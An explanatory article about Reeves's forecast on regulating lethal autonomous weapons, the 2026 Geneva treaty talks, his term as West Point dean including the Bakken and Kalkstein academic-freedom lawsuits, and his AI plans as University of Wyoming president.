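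Reeves and colleagues came closest to giving advice when they discussed timing. They warned that states lose influence over a technology once it is cheap and widespread. They thought states had some time to agree on guidelines because only governments and big companies could afford large data centres. This was optimistic, because data centres limit who can develop advanced AI, but a group that obtains a finished program does not need one to run it on a drone. Their own footnote cites a scientist who thought autonomous weapons might be easier to make than self-driving cars.

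Reeves had called a ban premature in 2013, but here he warned against waiting too long. These positions are consistent if the later warning was about guidelines rather than a ban, but together they leave only a short period in which to act.

### The forecast and the Geneva talks

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons. The large majority shows that the subject had the notoriety the article described. But the vote is weak evidence against the forecast, because the resolution called for further consultations and did not commit any state to limits on its weapons.

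The meeting in Geneva on November 21, 2026 is a better test. The parties to the conventional weapons treaty agreed to start developing rules and gave experts two years to prepare a text, but left open whether the rules would be binding. According to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report, around 100 countries wanted binding rules, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and Russia's opposition weakened the outcome.

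Observers disagreed about how significant this was. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) gave a fairly hopeful account, while ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported no firm commitment. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stressed that the treaty's 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban.

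So far the forecast has held up. Reeves and colleagues expected the United States to keep rejecting strict limits, and it has. They also wrote that even starting negotiations on a legal agreement would be difficult, and more than five years later states have agreed to draft rules without deciding whether those rules will be legally binding. The prediction was fairly safe, since the American and Russian positions were already public and the paper hedged it with "may". A binding text in 2028 accepted by the main military powers would prove it wrong.

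Supporters of binding rules could also go ahead without those powers, as opponents of landmines did. In 1997, after the conventional weapons talks had produced only restrictions, 122 states signed a separate treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Watts noted that the treaty had 162 parties by 2015, but not China, India, Russia or the United States. Reeves and his colleagues did not say whether a similar treaty on autonomous weapons would count as a success.

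They mentioned another option, a guide by international experts on the model of the *Tallinn Manual*. The Lieber Institute has since begun a similar project. According to *Fall 2025 Military Law Watts Bio* (2025), from Texas Tech University, Watts co-directs its work on a West Point manual on the international law that applies to artificial intelligence in war. Such a manual would not bind any state, but experts can finish it without waiting for the United States and Russia to agree.

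## What did he do as dean, and what followed?

Reeves was dean of West Point from May 2021 to June 2026. He reorganised its departments. In 2025 his office restricted what professors could publish, and he told them to keep their beliefs out of the classroom. One professor challenged both measures in court and won. Another has sued over the teaching of climate science, and that case is still open. Reeves has since left the Army to run the University of Wyoming.

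### The office and how he got it

The Dean of the Academic Board runs West Point's academic programme, while the superintendent, a lieutenant general, commands the academy. The dean guides the board that oversees admissions, the curriculum and the faculty (Garcia, 2021, *West Point promotes, recognizes new Dean during COR ceremony*).

President Biden nominated Reeves, the Senate confirmed him, and the Army announced the appointment on April 29, 2021, according to West Point. He became the 15th dean at a ceremony on May 28, where his wife and daughters pinned on his brigadier general's star. His predecessor, Cindy Jebb, left to become president of Ramapo College in New Jersey, and Reeves also moved to a university presidency five years later.

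According to Reeves's own biography, he oversaw more than 700 faculty and staff, 13 departments and a budget of about $80 million a year. The biography also lists West Point Press, the academy's publisher, and an endowment for the press among his achievements. It is a reasonable source for the size of the budget but a weaker one for how much of the work was his. In an undated West Point Association of Graduates podcast, *The Dean on Educating Future Military Leaders*, he defended the press as one of several projects that give cadets experience outside the classroom.

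### The new departments

The reorganisation began in the summer of 2024, when the academy created the Department of Law and Philosophy and combined English with world languages. In July 2025 it launched three more departments: Mechanical and Aerospace Engineering, Civil and Environmental Engineering, and Geography and Earth Sciences. The history department then became History and War Studies and took in the academy's newest major. Reeves explained this last change by saying that "officers must be experts in the art of warfare" (Sanjuan, 2025, *West Point Expands Academic Modernization*).

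Sanjuan was his associate dean for communications, so her account gives the academy's view. She wrote that the changes followed more than three years of planning, which means it had begun by the middle of 2022. The reorganisation therefore wasn't just a response to the Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, though its emphasis on war suited the Pentagon's new leadership.

### The memorandum on outside speech

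On January 27, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14185, "Restoring America's Fighting Force". It barred the military academies from promoting a list of "un-American" and "divisive" theories, including the idea that the country's founding documents are racist or sexist. It also required them to teach that America and those documents "remain the most powerful force for good in human history".

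Dean's Policy and Operating Memorandum 03-24 took effect at West Point on February 13. It required professors to get their department head's approval before addressing any outside audience on a subject within their expertise, if they were on duty or used West Point's name, even just to say where they taught. The memorandum's examples included journal articles, conference papers, podcasts and social media posts.

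The memorandum's number, 03-24, looks like part of a 2024 series, so it may have been drafted before the executive order. In practice, the academy soon connected the two. Colonel Joshua Berry, the deputy head of Law and Philosophy, told a professor in 2025 that most successful requests involved scholarship that did not conflict with executive orders or Pentagon directives. He said requests had failed when the work did conflict or was personal opinion about current events rather than research.

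Colonel Krista Watts, Reeves's vice dean for operations, signed the memorandum "for the Dean of the Academic Board". She was acting on his authority, so the policy was still his, and he introduced and defended it at a faculty meeting a few weeks later, according to the complaint summarised in Seibel's (2026) *Opinion & Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Motion to Dismiss*.

The evidence about his motives is much weaker. The complaint alleges that Colonel Julia Coxen, another department head, described the policy as "radical compliance" by senior officers who wanted to protect their positions. It also alleges that Colonel Winston Williams, who had worked with Reeves on the Lieber Institute's books, said the aim was to protect Reeves and the superintendent, Lieutenant General Steven Gilland. Both remarks come from one man's account of private conversations, which was never tested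 at trial.

### The remarks of August 2025

On August 12, 2025, Reeves spoke to the whole faculty about teaching. He called the classroom a "professional environment" and said professors who found themselves leading cadets towards a particular belief were wrong. "That's not what we do," he told them. "They don't need to know what I believe."

It is debatable how much this warning restricted professors. Taken literally, it was about advocacy, and many professors keep their politics out of class by choice. A professor can say that a dissenting judge had the better argument without trying to convert anyone. But the last sentence goes further than advocacy, and the speaker was a general with authority over everyone in the room. Tim Bakken, a civilian law professor, took it as an order to stop giving students his opinions at all.

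Bakken had taught at West Point since 2000. He and Reeves had spent ten years in the same department, which Reeves had briefly headed. Bakken was also a known critic of West Point, and his 2020 book, *The Cost of Loyalty*, accused the American military of dishonesty and hubris. After the August speech, he stopped answering when students asked his opinion of cases, including *McCleskey v. Kemp*, a Supreme Court decision on the death penalty.

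### Bakken v. U.S. Military Academy

Bakken sued on September 22, 2025, on behalf of himself and the academy's other civilian professors. The defendants were West Point, Gilland, Reeves, Watts, Williams, Berry and Lieutenant Colonel Caitlin Chiaramonte, who reviewed the law faculty's requests. He sued the officers only in their official capacities, so the case concerned their offices' policies, not their personal liability.

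West Point pointed out that it had never disciplined Bakken under the memorandum or refused him permission for anything, but he had avoided asking. He said he had given up writing about subjects such as prosecutors' ethics and the legality of American attacks on boats suspected of carrying drugs. He had also appeared on a podcast without naming his employer, which he thought made him less credible. His book, due out in August 2026, was partly critical of the government, and he did not expect the academy to approve it.

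Judge Cathy Seibel, of the federal court in White Plains, New York, ruled for him on May 26, 2026. She first had to decide whether the First Amendment protected this speech. Under the Supreme Court's *Garcetti* decision, public employees generally have no such protection when they speak as part of their jobs. That rule would leave professors with very little protection, since most of their job is speaking and writing. Seibel instead followed an appeals court decision, *Heim*, that requires judges to weigh a public university professor's interest in speaking against the employer's interests. She also required the government to give a stronger justification because West Point had restricted speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards.

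In her memorandum, the judge therefore found it largely irrelevant that permission had never been refused, because the harm lay in having to ask for it under a threat of discipline, however vague. Law & Crime's *Judge decrees West Point censored law prof after Trump executive order* quotes her as saying that "at worst" the policy censored research to align it with the administration's views.

The classroom question was closer because cadets are soldiers, and Seibel accepted that courts should defer more to a military academy about what it teaches them than about what its professors publish. She thought a ban on opinions might be acceptable for military professors. But Bakken was a civilian teaching courses separate from military training, and West Point had offered "no real justification" for the restriction. She wrote that cadets "are not snowflakes" and that future officers need practice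 in judging competing views.

Her reasoning is strongest on the memorandum, which was in writing and plainly covered ordinary scholarship. Her reasoning on the classroom depends largely on whether Reeves had issued a "blanket ban", as she called it, and the quoted part of his speech is vaguer than that. West Point could have clarified this by telling Bakken that he was free to answer his students' questions, but it evidently did not.

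The ruling was a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until the case ends, and it had two parts. The first stopped West Point from enforcing the memorandum against any civilian professor. The second protected only Bakken's right to share his views with his students. Neither covered the military officers who make up most of the faculty.

The case ended without a trial later in the year, probably on September 8. The parties agreed to make the injunction permanent. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulated Judgment* declares the memorandum unconstitutional as it applied to civilian professors, and the classroom directive unconstitutional as it applied to Bakken. The government did not admit liability. It said it had agreed to the judgment only to allow a full appeal of the May ruling, and it kept the right to appeal. There was no public sign of an appeal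 by early December 2026.

The judgment names Brigadier General Nicholas Gist instead of Reeves, because when an official sued in an official capacity leaves office, the successor automatically becomes the defendant. (A footnote says that Gist replaced himself, but it must mean that he replaced Reeves.) Reeves therefore owes nothing under the judgment, although it strikes down a policy issued in his name and a directive based on his speech.

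### Kalkstein v. U.S. Military Academy

Adam Kalkstein, a civilian who taught climate science at West Point for more than 17 years, has made more personal accusations. On August 24, 2026, he sued the academy, Reeves, Gilland and Colonel Mark Read, the head of Geography and Earth Sciences. *West Point Professor Sues UW President, Says He Lost Job* (McFarland, 2026) gives the fullest account of his complaint. No court has ruled on any of his claims.

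According to the complaint, Read told Kalkstein in May 2025 that Reeves's office had eliminated his tenured position as part of a staff reduction. Read denied that climate science had anything to do with it. Kalkstein was then partway through a $750,000 research grant. That summer the academy let him stay on a fixed-term contract paid for by grants, but he had to give up his tenure and severance pay.

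Kalkstein alleges that on September 11 supervisors relayed a spoken order to remove every mention of human causes of climate change from courses. They also warned that the academy would probably dissolve the department if anyone went to the press or politicians. Kalkstein objected, then gave in a day later so his colleagues would not have to take over his classes. He also raised the matter with West Point's lawyers and, according to Army Times, its inspector general.

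Reeves met with the department on November 5. A staff member presented slides showing that the department had complied with the order. Kalkstein said that teaching climatology this way was like teaching law without mentioning the Constitution, and told Reeves, "right now, I'm a liar and a fraud." By Kalkstein's account, Reeves asked angrily who set West Point's agenda. Kalkstein answered that the commander in chief did, but within the Constitution. Reeves suggested that Kalkstein resign, and when he refused, Reeves shouted that he had seen enough, threatened the department again and walked out.

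Kalkstein continued to obey the order. In May 2026 Read told him that West Point would not renew his contract after December, citing "poor character and temperament". According to Army Times, the complaint says officials used the meeting with Reeves as evidence.

Kalkstein claims that he lost his job twice for the same reason, and the second claim looks stronger than the first. West Point cut his tenured post four months before the alleged order, during a wider reduction, and his evidence of a political motive is circumstantial. He points out that another professor who lost a post also taught a subject out of favour with the administration, and that West Point was opening a new centre in nearly the same field. But if officials cited the November meeting when they ended his contract, they tied the decision directly to his protest. Others attended that meeting, so a court should be able to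 establish what Reeves said.

It is less clear who gave the September order. Climate Litigation Database's *Kalkstein v. U.S. Military Academy* (2026) summarises the complaint as saying that the geography programme director "relayed" it, which leaves its author unnamed. The account of the November meeting describes Reeves enforcing the order but does not show that he wrote it.

The *Bakken* ruling helps Kalkstein but doesn't decide his case. It protected a professor's opinions about the subjects he was teaching, while Kalkstein is challenging an order about what the subject should include. Universities normally have wide control over their courses, and West Point could point out that Seibel herself quoted an earlier opinion listing "what may be taught" among a university's freedoms. Kalkstein can reply that leaving a topic out of a crowded course is different from removing an established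 scientific finding because the President dislikes it.

Kalkstein wants his tenured post back, damages, and an order against further restrictions on teaching. As in *Bakken*, he is suing the officials only in their official capacities. That is odd in Reeves's case, since Reeves had already left the deanship and only West Point can now rehire Kalkstein. Damages are also unlikely, because such a suit is in effect against the government, which generally has not consented to pay damages for constitutional violations.

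Reeves has not publicly given his side. His office at Wyoming referred McFarland to West Point, which declined to comment because of the litigation. The Climate Litigation Database lists the case as pending, with the complaint as the only filing, so the government is not known to have answered. On December 2, Silva (2026) still attributed the account to Kalkstein in *West Point Professor Says Academy Fired Him*.

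Mullen (2026), in *University of Wyoming optimistic on academic freedom despite censorship lawsuit*, reported in September that faculty leaders in Wyoming largely backed Reeves despite the suit. He had been president for less than three months, so they had little experience of him.

### President of the University of Wyoming

The university's trustees chose Reeves on April 2, 2026. Bakken had sued more than six months earlier, but the ruling against West Point was still eight weeks away and Kalkstein had not yet sued. Reeves retired from the Army and took office on July 1 as the 29th president of the university, the only four-year one in the state.

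He succeeded Ed Seidel, who had served for six years. Victor (2026), in *UW’s new president inherits ‘momentum’ and challenges, his predecessor says*, described strong fundraising and persistent enrolment problems. Klingsporn (2026), in *Despite headwinds, University of Wyoming’s new president is bullish on the future*, reported a $15 million budget shortfall.

In his first state of the university speech, on September 8, Reeves talked more about expansion than cuts. He said the university couldn't abandon big-time college sport, although he called its finances "insane". He wanted to build research around energy, critical minerals, national security and the infrastructure for artificial intelligence, since Wyoming has uranium and rare earths. McFarland (2026), in *University Of Wyoming President*, reports that Reeves aims to make the university one of the country's leading state institutions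 in AI. These plans will be hard to pay for while the university is short of money.

He was firmest about AI in teaching, saying, "This isn't a choice." He argued that AI is upending the model in which a professor passes on information and then tests students on it, because anyone with a phone now has cheap access to knowledge. "Knowledge is no longer the advantage; judgment is the advantage," he told the audience. He wanted students to learn to use AI without letting their critical thinking waste away.

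Seibel rejected the classroom directive for a similar reason, arguing that future leaders learn judgment by hearing and testing different views. Reeves could answer that students develop better judgment when professors keep their conclusions to themselves. But a professor who explains why an argument persuades her also shows students how to judge one, and if he is right about knowledge, AI makes that part of teaching more valuable.

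His plans for this are still vague. In the speech he said he had "a huge group of really smart people" working on AI, but he did not name the group or announce any results. It may be a new task force or include a commission he inherited. Before he arrived, the university had set up the 12-member President's AI Across the University Commission to guide policy and help staff use AI responsibly, according to News Letter Journal's *UW establishes AI Across the University Commission*. In February, Wyoming Public Media's *A new AI commission at UW considers research and learning applications* (2026) reported that the commission was drafting campus guidelines and would issue its first report later in the year.
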